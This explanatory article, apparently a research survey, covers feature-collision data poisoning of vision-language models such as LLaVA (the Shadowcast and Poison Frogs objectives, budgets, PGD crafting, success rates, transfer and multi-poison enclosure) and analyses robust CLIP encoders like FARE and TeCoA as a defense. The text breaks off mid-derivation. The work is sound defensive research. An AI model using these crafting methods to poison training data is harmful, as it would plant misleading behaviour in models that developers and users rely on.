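# Adversarially robust vision encoders as a defense against feature-collision poisoning

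## What is a feature-collision poison, and what does the vision encoder have to do with it?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. Developers adapt VLMs by training them on images paired with text, and some of these pairs usually come from the web or from outside contributors. An attacker who slips altered pairs into the training data can change what the model learns, which is called data poisoning. A human reviewer has little chance of catching one kind, the feature-collision poison, because its text matches what the image appears to show. Inside the model, however, the image produces nearly the same numbers as an image of something else.

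Those numbers come from one component, the vision encoder, so one possible defense is to replace it with a robust encoder, whose output stays nearly constant when an image changes slightly.

### The parts of a vision-language model

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model with a simple layout that consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI had already trained to match images with captions. It cuts an image into small square patches and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. These vectors are the image's features. The connector is a single matrix that converts each feature vector to the length of the vectors the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, processes the converted image vectors and the user's question as one sequence and generates an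 answer.

The language model never receives a pixel. Whatever it can learn about an image has to pass through the features.

Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, they used 595,000 image-caption pairs to adjust only the connector, so that it would turn image vectors into vectors the language model could use. In the second, called visual instruction tuning, they trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about images. The encoder stayed frozen in both stages, meaning that its weights did not change.

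The successor model, LLaVA-1.5, keeps this plan. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single matrix with a small two-layer network and used a version of CLIP that reads images of 336 by 336 pixels. *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, still freezes CLIP and trains only the connector and a set of LoRA parameters (small added matrices trained in place of the whole language model). Freezing the encoder is common but optional, and the choice matters because the attack is easiest when the encoder cannot change.

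### Perturbation budgets and projected gradient descent

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A perturbation budget, written ε, caps how far an attacker may move any of these values. With ε = 8/255 every value may go up or down by at most 8 steps. In symbols, for an original image b and an altered image x,

‖x − b‖∞ ≤ ε

where the left side is the largest change to any single value. The cap is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted it in that spirit and named better measures of visual similarity as a task for later research.

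A cap of 8 steps sounds tight, but an image of 336 by 336 pixels has about 339,000 colour values, and the attacker may choose the direction of each one. Projected gradient descent is the standard way to choose. The attacker first picks a quantity L to make small. Calculus gives the gradient of L, which indicates for every colour value whether raising or lowering it would reduce L. The attacker moves all values one small step α in the helpful direction, pulls back any value that has left the budget, and repeats:

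x ← Π( x − α · sign(∇L(x)) )

Here Π is the projection, or pulling-back step. Mądry and colleagues used the procedure to maximize a classifier's error, but a poisoner uses it to minimize the distance between two sets of features.

### The collision objective

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, worked out feature collision for image classifiers. The attacker picks a base image b, which is the picture to alter, and a target image t, which is the picture whose features the poison should imitate. Writing f for the network up to its last layer before the classification, the attacker looks for the image x that minimises

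‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the features of x towards those of the target. The second penalizes x for differing from the base image in pixels, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Shafahi and colleagues say both terms can be small at once because f is so complex and nonlinear that similar-looking inputs can lie far apart in feature space.

This penalty form has no hard limit on any pixel. In their supplement Shafahi and colleagues also gave a version with one, allowing each value to move by only 2 steps out of 255, and the attack worked as well as before. Shadowcast, the attack on VLMs that Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed, uses the hard limit too:

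minimise ‖F(x) − F(t)‖ subject to ‖x − b‖∞ ≤ ε

with F now the VLM's vision encoder. The vocabulary of that paper can trip a reader up. It calls the subject of the base image the "destination concept" and the subject of the target image the "original concept", because the model's answers are supposed to move from the latter to the former. The features of the poison image move the opposite way.

### How the poison changes answers about clean images

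One of Shadowcast's test cases makes a model call Donald Trump "Joe Biden". The attacker takes a photo of Biden as the base image and alters it until its features are close to those of a photo of Trump. The accompanying text describes Biden, so a reviewer who opens the pair sees a picture of Biden with an accurate description.

During training, the encoder converts the altered photo into Trump-like features. The language model gets these features along with a text about Biden, and training adjusts its weights to make that text more likely given such features. When a user later uploads an unaltered photo of Trump, the encoder correctly produces Trump-like features, and the model answers that this is Biden. The poison therefore has the same effect on the language model as a photo of Trump with the wrong caption. The mismatch arises only in the encoder's output, which nobody checks against the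 caption.

The poison's features don't have to match the target's exactly. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) states the condition for a classifier. Training puts the poison on the base image's side of the decision boundary, with some margin. If the target is closer to the poison than that margin, it ends up on the same side. A VLM that writes free text has no single decision boundary, so the condition applies only as an analogy. It still suggests that a defense has to keep the poison's features far enough from the target's that what the model learns about one does not affect how it treats the other.

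Shafahi and colleagues froze all but the last layer of InceptionV3, a classification network, and retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish, with a single poison image added to the training data. They repeated this for 1,099 target images, and the attack succeeded every time. The decision boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, while accuracy on other test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The attack always worked partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison. The researchers warn that success rates on other transfer-learning tasks will not generally reach 100%.

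When all layers were trained, in a test with a smaller network and small images, a single poison failed. The network adjusted its early layers until the poison's features were back among those of the base class, and the target stayed in its own class. The attackers needed about 50 poisons, each overlaid with the target image at 30% opacity, and even then they succeeded only about 60% of the time. Training the feature extractor can therefore partly repair the flaw that the poison exploits. LLaVA-style visual instruction tuning keeps the vision encoder frozen, so it can't make this repair.

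### Shadowcast's experiments

Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a limited number of image-text pairs to the training data but cannot control the training itself. Each pair must look harmless, with text that matches the picture. To write the texts, the researchers had a VLM caption the base images and a language model rephrase the captions to express the desired concept clearly.

The main victim model was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. Its language model was trained with LoRA for one epoch while its vision encoder stayed frozen. The clean training set held 3,500 images paired with detailed descriptions. The perturbation budget was ε = 8/255. Crafting each poison image took 2,000 steps of projected gradient descent, or about 86 seconds on a single workstation graphics card, so computing power is hardly an obstacle to this attack.

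The researchers tested the attack on four tasks. Two tried to make the model give a wrong label, identifying Trump as Biden or a check-engine light as a low-fuel light. The other two tried to make it tell a misleading story, praising junk food as nutritious or children's video games as good for physical health. For each task, the researchers collected about 200 images of each concept to craft the poisons, and paired target and base images at random. Using many pairs matters because each collision imitates only one photo, while the attacker wants to change answers about a whole subject. They then tested the model on 200 images of the target subject that they had not used for crafting.

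For the label tasks, the attack success rate is the share of test images for which the model mentions the false label and not the true one. It passed 60% with 30 poisons, which is under 1% of the training data. With 50 poisons, it exceeded 95% for Trump-to-Biden and 80% for the warning lights. Scores on VizWiz and GQA, two standard visual question answering tests, barely changed, so a developer who checked only general performance would not have noticed the attack.

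The persuasion tasks measure the poison's effect less cleanly than the label tasks do. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judged whether each answer fitted the false story, and its verdicts matched human raters' in 99% of the cases compared. But LLaVA-1.5 trained only on clean data already described video games as good for physical health on about half of the test images. A success rate of 80% on that task, for example, would therefore reflect a much smaller change than 80% on the warning-light task.

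It is less certain how far the numbers carry over to other models. Xu and colleagues also poisoned a second VLM, MiniGPT-v2, using its own encoder to craft the images, and reported success above 50% with 50 poisons. Feature collision was much less successful in *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026), which tested it on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B, during direct preference optimization, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With the same budget of 8/255, collision poisons succeeded in 12.5% of cases on an identity task that used Shadowcast's own Biden and Trump images, and in about 2% on two tasks about the colours of cars and traffic lights. Jian and Yang suggest that preference training depends on finer distinctions of meaning than classification does. The comparison is loose, since the model and the form of training both differ from Shadowcast's, and collision served as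 a baseline for a rival attack they were proposing. It is still a reason to treat the 95% as a figure for LLaVA-1.5 under instruction tuning and not for VLMs in general.

### Why the encoder is a candidate for defense

The encoder F is the only part of the model that appears in the collision objective. An attacker needs no access to the connector, the language model or the rest of the training data. Many VLMs use a publicly released encoder, as LLaVA does with CLIP, so an attacker can often download F for free.

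A defender can use the same dependence, because a collision computed for one encoder may not hold for another. Zhu and colleagues point out that different feature extractors define different feature spaces, so a small distance in one does not guarantee a small distance in another. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) state more directly in *Bullseye Polytope* that feature collision fails when the attacker does not know the extractor.

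Poisons can work on a VLM even when they were crafted with a different vision encoder. Xu and colleagues crafted poisons with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, whose encoders differ from LLaVA-1.5's, and then trained LLaVA-1.5 on them. The attack was weaker but generally still worked, and success rose with the number of poisons in every combination of task and crafting model except one (the junk-food task with poisons from MiniGPT-v2). They think the attack transfers because, as was already known, a perturbation that misleads one vision model often misleads others.

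Swapping one ordinary encoder for another would therefore give a developer only partial protection, and only until the attacker learns which encoder is now in use and can craft new poisons against it. A robust encoder would have to prevent even an attacker who has a copy of it from bringing the features of a Biden photo close to those of a Trump photo within the perturbation budget.

Xu and colleagues did not test this or any other dedicated defense. They found that the attack largely survives JPEG compression and random cropping of the training images, and they listed data filtering and adversarial training (training on inputs perturbed to be as harmful as possible) as future work. They expected such methods to be hard to adapt to VLMs because the loss functions and architectures differ from those of classifiers, the methods need a lot of computation, and the model's ordinary performance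 may suffer. Adversarially training only the encoder, before attaching a language model to it, should ease the first two problems, but the third would remain.

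## How is a vision encoder made robust?

Developers make a vision encoder robust through adversarial training, in which they attack the encoder throughout training and adjust its weights until the attacks have little effect. Later work still uses Mądry and colleagues' formulation of this method. The versions used to train CLIP, LLaVA's encoder, differ mainly in what the simulated attack is designed to damage. That choice also affects whether a language model trained with the original CLIP can still use the robust version.

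### One step of adversarial training

Write F for the encoder, θ for its weights and L for a loss, a number that grows as the encoder's output for an image gets worse. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of the average over training images x of [ max of L(F(z)) over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The part in brackets is an attacker's problem of finding the image z with the largest loss among all images within the perturbation budget ε around x. The trainer wants weights for which even this worst image has a small loss. The budget ε is the encoder's training radius.

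In practice, training alternates between the two problems. With the settings that Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues chose in *Robust CLIP* (2024), one step runs as follows:

1. The program loads a batch of 128 clean images.
2. For each image it searches for a harmful perturbation by projected gradient descent, with the sign of each step reversed so that the loss rises. The search takes 10 steps of 1/255 each.
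3. The program holds the perturbed images fixed, computes the loss on them, and shifts the encoder's weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.
4. It throws the perturbed images away. They exploited the old weights, and the next batch needs perturbations that exploit the new ones.

Projected gradient descent only approximates the worst-case image, so training against it does not prove that the encoder is robust. A stronger attack may find perturbations that the training attack missed.

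The search also adds a lot of computation to training, since each update takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) say in *Double Visual Defense* that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times more computation. CLIP's ordinary training already ran for 32 epochs (full passes through the data) on 400 million image-text pairs, so most researchers adapt a trained CLIP instead of training one from scratch. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) lists eight methods as adversarial fine-tuning, and six of them change only the image encoder.

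Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two epochs on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, and estimated that this took about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training. A rough count gives a similar figure. Two epochs over ImageNet's 1.28 million images, at eleven passes per image, come to 28 million passes, compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP.

### TeCoA trains against a fixed list of class names

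CLIP consists of two encoders, F for images and T for texts, whose outputs lie in the same space. It measures how well an image fits a text by the cosine similarity

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with texts such as "A photo of a dog", one for every class, and picks the most similar. It needs no training on the classes in question, which is why researchers call this zero-shot classification.

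Mao, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, built the first adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP on this procedure. They named it TeCoA, for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. For an image of class y and class texts t₁ to t_K, the loss is

L = −log( exp cos(F(z), T(t_y)) / Σ_k exp cos(F(z), T(t_k)) )

The attack makes the image less similar to the text for its own class and more similar to the texts for other classes. Training adjusts the image encoder to undo this and leaves the text encoder unchanged. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), which compares such defenses, describes the aim as keeping images and texts correctly matched under perturbation. Conventional adversarial training of a classifier would break that match.

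Mao and colleagues trained a small version of CLIP with TeCoA for ten epochs, using a training radius of 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues applied TeCoA to ViT-L/14, the version LLaVA uses, with radii of 2/255 and 4/255. They also retrained the small version with their own settings and got better ImageNet results than Mao and colleagues' model, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain TeCoA's weaknesses in their comparisons.

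Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons why a TeCoA encoder fits less well into a VLM. The loss involves only the ImageNet class texts, so training may distort the features of anything that ImageNet has no class for. And since cosine similarity ignores length, the encoder could multiply each image's features by a different factor without changing the loss or the predictions of a classifier based on cosine similarity. This would change the input to LLaVA's connector, which receives the features with their lengths intact.

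### FARE keeps the old features as its anchor

Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) to avoid both problems. They keep a frozen copy F₀ of the original encoder and use the loss

L = ‖F(z) − F₀(x)‖²

where x is the clean image and z the perturbed one. The attack drives the features of the perturbed image as far as it can from what the original CLIP produced for the clean image, and training pulls them back. The method uses no labels and no text encoder, so it would work with any set of images. The researchers chose ImageNet to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair.

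This loss also keeps the new features of clean images close to the old ones, in length as well as direction. The clean image is itself within the budget, so the worst-case loss is at least ‖F(x) − F₀(x)‖², and making the loss small makes this distance small too. A connector and a language model trained on the old features can therefore use the new ones without retraining.

Schlarmann and colleagues measured the mean squared distance between each encoder's features and the original CLIP's features of the clean image, on 500 ImageNet images not used in training.

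| Encoder (training radius) | Clean image | Image attacked within 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA's features differ from the original encoder's even without an attack, and an attack adds fairly little to that distance. The initial shift is still a problem for a connector trained on the original features. With the larger training radius, FARE reproduces the original features somewhat less accurately but is more stable under attack. Both training radii are well below the 8/255 that Shadowcast allows for its poisons.

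They also proved that staying close to the old features preserves the match between images and texts. For every image x and text t,

| cos(F(x), T(t)) − cos(F₀(x), T(t)) | ≤ 2 ‖F(x) − F₀(x)‖ / max( ‖F(x)‖, ‖F₀(x)‖ )

A cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors scaled to length one, so replacing one image vector with another changes the similarity to a text vector by at most the distance between the two scaled image vectors. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most twice the unscaled distance divided by the length of either image vector. For example, if the longer image vector has length 20 and fine-tuning has moved the features by a distance of 1, no image-text similarity can have changed by more than 0.1.

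The bound covers all texts, including those about subjects missing from ImageNet, whereas TeCoA's loss gives no such guarantee. But the bound is useful only when the features stay close, and training enforces that only on ImageNet photos. It also concerns image-text similarity, which CLIP uses to classify images. LLaVA never computes that similarity, so the argument for LLaVA depends directly on the features staying close.

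### The loss acts on one vector and LLaVA reads hundreds

An appendix to *Robust CLIP* reveals a gap in this argument. CLIP's encoder produces one vector per patch and a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the whole image and that CLIP compares with texts. Schlarmann and colleagues computed the FARE loss on the class token alone, but LLaVA reads the vectors of all tokens, taken from the encoder's second-to-last layer.

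FARE therefore constrains LLaVA's input only indirectly, through the last layer, which computes the final class token from the previous layer's vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues say that in early experiments a loss on all tokens took more memory and computation without improving the results. LLaVA withstood attacks on its answers much better after they swapped in the FARE encoder, so some of the robustness does reach the patch vectors.

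The gap may matter more for feature collision because, at least in principle, many different sets of patch vectors can lead to the same class token. An attacker who knows which vectors the VLM reads can target them directly without moving the class token. The distances in the table can't rule this out because they come from the same loss that FARE uses in training. A developer relying on a robust encoder to protect against poisons should measure how far the patch vectors move, or include them in the loss, which takes more computation.

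### What later recipes change

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, remove the frozen copy. They feed the clean image and the perturbed one through the same encoder and train it to make the two outputs point in the same direction:

L = −½ [ cos(F(z), stop(F(x))) + cos(F(x), stop(F(z))) ]

Here "stop" means that training treats the term as a constant. Without this or a similar measure, the encoder could minimize the loss by giving every image the same features, which would be stable but useless. FARE doesn't need one because its frozen copy gives different images different anchors.

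Hossain and Imteaj argue that squared distance captures meaning poorly in high-dimensional spaces. For unit vectors, however, squared distance and cosine similarity contain the same information, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). The real effect of switching to cosine similarity is to leave feature length unconstrained again, the property that made TeCoA awkward for VLMs. Hossain and Imteaj nevertheless put the encoder into LLaVA with the connector frozen and report good captions. Perhaps two epochs of gentle fine-tuning from CLIP's own weights are too short for the lengths to drift far. It is unclear whether the method uses labels, because the formula for the perturbation contains the image's true label but the training description says that labels are discarded.

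Several methods reintroduce text into fine-tuning. TeCoA's successor PMG-AFT adds a loss term that keeps the classifier's predictions close to those of the original CLIP. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on a classification dataset weakens the encoder because it departs from CLIP's pre-training. Its method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes on image-text pairs from the web. According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), AdvFLYP also matches the features and predictions of the original model. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) creates the perturbations using richer descriptions instead of class names.

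*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) compared the attacks used to train TeCoA, FARE and the paper's own method, QT-AFT, which combines FARE's feature-distance attack with an attack on the match between image and caption. The study perturbed 10,000 ImageNet images and used the original CLIP to measure each one's cosine similarity to a detailed caption and to the clean image. Clean images had a similarity of 0.313 to their captions. TeCoA's attack lowered this to 0.203, FARE's to 0.157 and QT-AFT's to 0.091. FARE's attack, however, moved the features furthest from those of the clean image, leaving a similarity of 0.271, compared with 0.370 for QT-AFT and 0.597 for TeCoA.

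QT-AFT is designed for robustness across many classification tasks, so the caption column matters most for its purpose. For poisoning, similarity to the clean image's features is more relevant, because a feature-collision poison also works on features without using any text. By that measure, FARE's training attack is the most similar to a poisoner's, although it pushes features away from their original values and a poisoner pushes them towards a chosen target.

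*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFT, which also combines a feature loss with a caption loss. The feature loss is FARE's squared distance to the frozen original encoder's features. The caption loss pulls the perturbed image towards its own caption and away from whichever other caption in the batch is currently most similar to it. QT-AFT had used descriptive captions in adversarial training the year before, although the DAFT paper presents them as new. Like FARE, DAFT fine-tunes the encoder once and then puts it into LLaVA without further training.

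*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder using descriptions written by a language model. The researchers attach CLIP to a language model of 450 million parameters, small enough to limit the compute needed for training, and create perturbed images with FARE's feature distance. The resulting vision-language model (VLM) describes both the clean and perturbed images. Direct preference optimization trains the VLM to prefer the clean image's description, and a second term raises the probability of that description when the VLM is given the perturbed image. Training changes only the encoder's weights.

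Liu, Gui and colleagues trained for two epochs on ImageNet with a radius of 2/255, then moved the encoder into the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. AdPO gives the encoder feedback through the vectors that a language model receives as input, which narrows the gap between class token and patches. However, its training loss rewards good descriptions and doesn't require constant features, so an encoder could achieve a low loss even if its features change, as long as the small language model's descriptions stay the same.

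*Double Visual Defense* trains CLIP adversarially from scratch. Wang and colleagues argue that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits and harms the encoder's general abilities. They train their model, ΔCLIP, on DataComp-1B, a very large collection of web images. The attack perturbs the images so that they match the wrong captions within a batch, and the encoder learns to match them to the right ones. To save computation, they begin with images of 112 by 112 pixels and a two-step attack, continue at 224 pixels with three steps, and finish with four steps at 336 pixels, the resolution LLaVA-1.5 uses. (Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE at 224 pixels.) They train the text encoder on clean data beforehand and then freeze it.

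### Installing the encoder before or after the poisons

A developer can swap any of these encoders into a finished VLM and leave all other weights unchanged. FARE, Sim-CLIP, AdPO and DAFT are all designed for this use. The swap takes little compute and suits defense against inference-time attacks, where someone gives an altered image to a trained model. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE at the end of training even for VLMs whose developers train the encoder along with the other weights.

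Swapping in a robust encoder after training is too late to defend against poisons. If a VLM has learned from Shadowcast's poisons with the ordinary CLIP in place, its language model's weights already link Trump-like features to the answer "Joe Biden". FARE is convenient to swap in because it gives unaltered images nearly the same features as CLIP does. For the same reason, the swapped model should still answer "Joe Biden" when shown an unaltered photo of Trump. This is an inference from how FARE works, but a fairly direct one.

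The robust encoder has a chance of blocking the attack only if it is in place before the model learns from untrusted data. The developer therefore swaps the encoder before instruction tuning and keeps it frozen during tuning, as in LLaVA. The language model then learns from the features the robust encoder assigns to the altered photo. If those features are still Biden-like, the model learns a correct fact about Biden. Wang and colleagues built ΔLLaVA in this order, using ordinary instruction tuning on top of ΔCLIP, and showed that it works on clean data.

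This order also widens the choice of encoders. TeCoA does not constrain feature length, but Schlarmann and colleagues note that retraining the connector could solve this, and LLaVA's own recipe retrains it during instruction tuning. ΔCLIP has no old features to preserve, so it needs a newly trained connector in any case. A FARE-like encoder is the more natural choice when a developer only wants to adapt a finished LLaVA with a few thousand new examples, as in Shadowcast's experiments, because the model already works before the new training begins.

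A developer can also train the whole VLM adversarially, as Wang and colleagues did with Δ²LLaVA. During instruction tuning, they perturb each image to make the model predict the wrong next word of the answer, and train it to predict the right one despite the perturbation. The same procedure produced a completely broken model when used with ordinary CLIP, so it needs an encoder that is already robust. It could also run on poisoned data, but its loss treats the text paired with each image as correct. Given an altered photo of Biden with Trump-like features and a text about Biden, it would train the model to write about Biden for that photo and every perturbed version of it. Any protection against feature collision would therefore have to come from the encoder keeping the photo's features Biden-like.

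## Why would a robust encoder prevent a collision?

A poison image starts with the features of its base image and must end up with those of the target. If small pixel changes can move an encoder's features only a short distance, they cannot make the poison's features match the target's.

### The displacement bound

With b, t and x again standing for the base image, the target image and the poison, and F for the VLM's encoder, two distances matter:

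D = ‖F(b) − F(t)‖

r(ε) = max of ‖F(z) − F(b)‖ over all z with ‖z − b‖∞ ≤ ε

D is the feature distance the poison has to cover, and r(ε) is the farthest the base image's features can move within the perturbation budget. By the triangle inequality, the direct route from base to target is no longer than the route through the poison, so D ≤ ‖F(b) − F(x)‖ + ‖F(x) − F(t)‖. The first term on the right is at most r(ε), which gives

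‖F(x) − F(t)‖ ≥ D − r(ε)

An attacker therefore needs r(ε) close to D. If r(ε) is much smaller, no perturbation within the budget produces a collision, even if the attacker has a copy of the encoder and unlimited time. But an encoder with r(ε) = D may still prevent a collision, because r(ε) measures movement in any direction and the attacker needs movement towards t.

A small r(ε) gives little protection if D is also small, because the protection depends on the ratio of r(ε) to D. Dividing all features by ten would shrink both distances tenfold and leave the poison just as close to its goal in relative terms.

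The measure of distance also matters, because the argument needs the triangle inequality. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, point out that 1 − cos(u, v) violates it, while its square root satisfies it. For example, if three vectors lie at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from the first to the third is 1 under both measures. The two shorter distances add up to only 0.59 under 1 − cos(u, v), but to 1.08 under its square root.

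### What FARE's loss implies for the bound

FARE, which trains an encoder F to keep perturbed images close to the original encoder F₀'s features for the clean image, limits r(ε) directly. Let L be the largest value its loss takes at the base image:

L = max of ‖F(z) − F₀(b)‖² over all z within the training radius of b

The poison's features F(x) then lie within √L of F₀(b). The base image's features F(b) do too, because the unaltered image is one of the candidates for z. By the triangle inequality, F(x) and F(b) are at most 2√L apart, so r(ε) ≤ 2√L for any budget ε up to the training radius.

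If the features of the clean image have drifted by a known distance c = ‖F(b) − F₀(b)‖, the limit tightens to √L + c. The mean squared distances that Schlarmann and colleagues measured give a rough estimate of this limit. For FARE trained at 4/255, the square roots of 81.9 (under attack) and 47.6 (without one) are about 9.0 and 6.9, so the attack moved the features by a root-mean-square distance of at most about 16. Ordinary CLIP has no drift, so its mean squared distance of 903.8 under attack means that the attack moved its features by about 30.

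FARE therefore cut the movement by at least about half, assuming the measured attacks came close to the worst case. The reduction may be much larger, since the same two figures are compatible with a movement of only 2. For TeCoA, the corresponding upper bound is about 35, which is higher than CLIP's actual movement, so we can't tell from these distances whether TeCoA's features are more stable than CLIP's.

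### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose the features lie on a line, with the base image, a photo of Biden, at 0 and the target, a photo of Trump, at 10, so that D = 10. The other Biden photos in the training data lie at 0 or below, and the Trump photos lie at 11 or above. The target is not in the training data because it represents a photo that a user uploads later. If a linear classifier places its boundary midway between the nearest training examples of the two classes, the boundary is at 5.5 and the classifier labels the target correctly.

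Suppose r = 10 for an ordinary encoder. The poison, labeled Biden, can reach 10. The classifier has to move its boundary to between 10 and 11, say 10.5, to fit the poison. The target at 10 is now on the Biden side, so the attack works.

With a robust encoder, let r = 3, so the poison can move no further than 3. The boundary moves to 7, midway between 3 and 11, and the target is still on the Trump side, 3 units from the boundary. The attack fails, which agrees with the condition Zhu and colleagues gave for a successful attack, that the distance from the poison to the target be less than the poison's margin. Here the distance is 7 and the margin is 4.

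Gradient training leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the clean classifier assigns a feature value u the probability 1/(1 + e^(u − 5.5)) of being Biden. With the usual logarithmic loss, each example causes a correction proportional to one minus the probability of its label. The poison at 10 has a 1% probability of being Biden, so its correction is proportional to 0.99. The poison at 3 causes a correction proportional to only 0.08, because the classifier already gives its label a 92% probability. Similarly, a language model trained on Biden-like features with a text about Biden should need little correction, though it has no single boundary to move.

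However, the robust encoder's poison did move the boundary from 5.5 to 7, so a Trump photo with an unusual feature value of 6.5 would now get the wrong label. Fifty poisons at 3 would start with a combined pull of about 3.8, nearly four times that of a single full collision. Their pull fades once the boundary is well past 3, but a poison at 10 keeps pulling until 10 is on the wrong side. Still, an attacker who shifts many images partway in the same direction may teach a VLM something, and the bound does not rule this out.

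### Several poisons can surround a target

Poisons can also work together without any of them colliding with the target. Zhu and colleagues proved that if the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with non-negative weights that add up to one, then any linear classifier that gives all the poisons the same label also gives the target that label. Their attack uses this result by placing the poisons around the target in feature space.

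The displacement bound also applies to this case. Each poison's features lie within r(ε) of its base image's features, so a weighted average of the poisons' features lies within r(ε) of the same weighted average of the base images' features. The attacker can therefore enclose the target only if some weighted average of the base images' features is within r(ε) of the target's features.

That distance can be shorter than D. Suppose two base images are at (0, 6) and (0, −6) and the target is at (8, 0). Each base image is 10 away from the target, but their midpoint is only 8 away. An encoder with r = 8 prevents either image from colliding with the target, but the attacker can move them to (8, 6) and (8, −6), with the target exactly between them. An encoder with r = 3 would block this. For an attack with dozens of poisons, a defender should therefore compare r(ε) with the distance from the target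 to the nearest average of base images, a stricter test than comparing it with D.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The limit of 2√L for an image depends on that image's own L, but training lowers the average loss over ImageNet photos. An average of 81.9 is compatible with up to a quarter of the images having four times that loss, which would double the limit on their movement. The attacker chooses the base images and can look for ones with a high loss. Photos of politicians or dashboard lights may also behave differently from ImageNet photos. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a gap between training images and new ones, because the search for the worst perturbation makes the loss more complex and adversarial training therefore needs more examples to generalize. The paper describes its bound on this gap as crude. The true L may also be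 larger than the measured one, because projected gradient descent only approximates the worst case.

For LLaVA, the bound also covers the wrong vector: it limits the movement of the class token and not of the patch vectors.

A more serious problem is that Xu and colleagues' 8/255 budget exceeds the training radii of 2/255 and 4/255. Taking two steps of 4/255 does not give a bound at 8/255 with twice the movement, because FARE ties the features to the original encoder's output.

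Let m be the image halfway between the base b and the poison x. Training at 4/255 keeps F(m) close to F₀(b). To bound the second half of the route, F(m) and F(x) would both need to be close to F₀(m), the original encoder's features for the halfway image. But a change of 4/255 can move the original encoder's features by about 30. If F₀(m) is 30 away from F₀(b) and F(m) stays within 9 of F₀(b), then F(m) is at least 21 away from F₀(m). So √L at m is at least 21, and the limit for the second half is at least 42, which is more than the original encoder's own movement. FARE's loss therefore guarantees less about the second half of the perturbation when the robust encoder resists the first half better. The features may still move very little between 4/255 and 8/255, but this would have to be measured.

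The classification accuracy results are discouraging here. Khodabandeh and colleagues trained three versions of CLIP with FARE at 4/255 and attacked them on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet. Their own method, LORE, adds a constraint to FARE's loss to keep each clean image's features within a set distance of its original features.

| CLIP version and method (trained at 4/255) | Clean accuracy | Attacked within 4/255 | Attacked within 8/255 |
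|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, FARE | 58.1% | 19.0% | 2.2% |
| ViT-B/16, LORE | 71.5% | 34.7% | 9.1% |
| ViT-B/32, FARE | 52.7% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| ViT-B/32, LORE | 68.4% | 10.7% | 0.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, FARE | 70.6% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, LORE | 73.5% | 40.3% | 10.4% |

Training with a larger radius helps only partly. In the larger of two versions of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, raising FARE's training radius from 4/255 to 8/255 increased accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 6.5% to 16.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 69.4%. LORE at the larger radius reached 21.8% under attack and kept 80.5% clean accuracy.

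These attacks are easier than feature-collision poisoning, though. They succeed as soon as an image crosses into any wrong class, and some wrong class is usually nearby. A feature-collision poison has to match the features of one particular subject, which may be much farther away. Low accuracy at 8/255 shows that features still move, but not that they can move all the way from Biden to Trump.

### Poisons made against the ordinary encoder

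How far a poison's features move also depends on which encoder the attacker used to craft it. If the attacker used ordinary CLIP and the developer uses a robust encoder, the attacker did not optimize the poison against the robust encoder, so the poison will usually move that encoder's features by less than r(ε), the maximum within the budget.

A first-order approximation shows how large the difference can be. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses it to analyse the effect of random noise on CLIP:

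F(b + δ) ≈ F(b) + J δ

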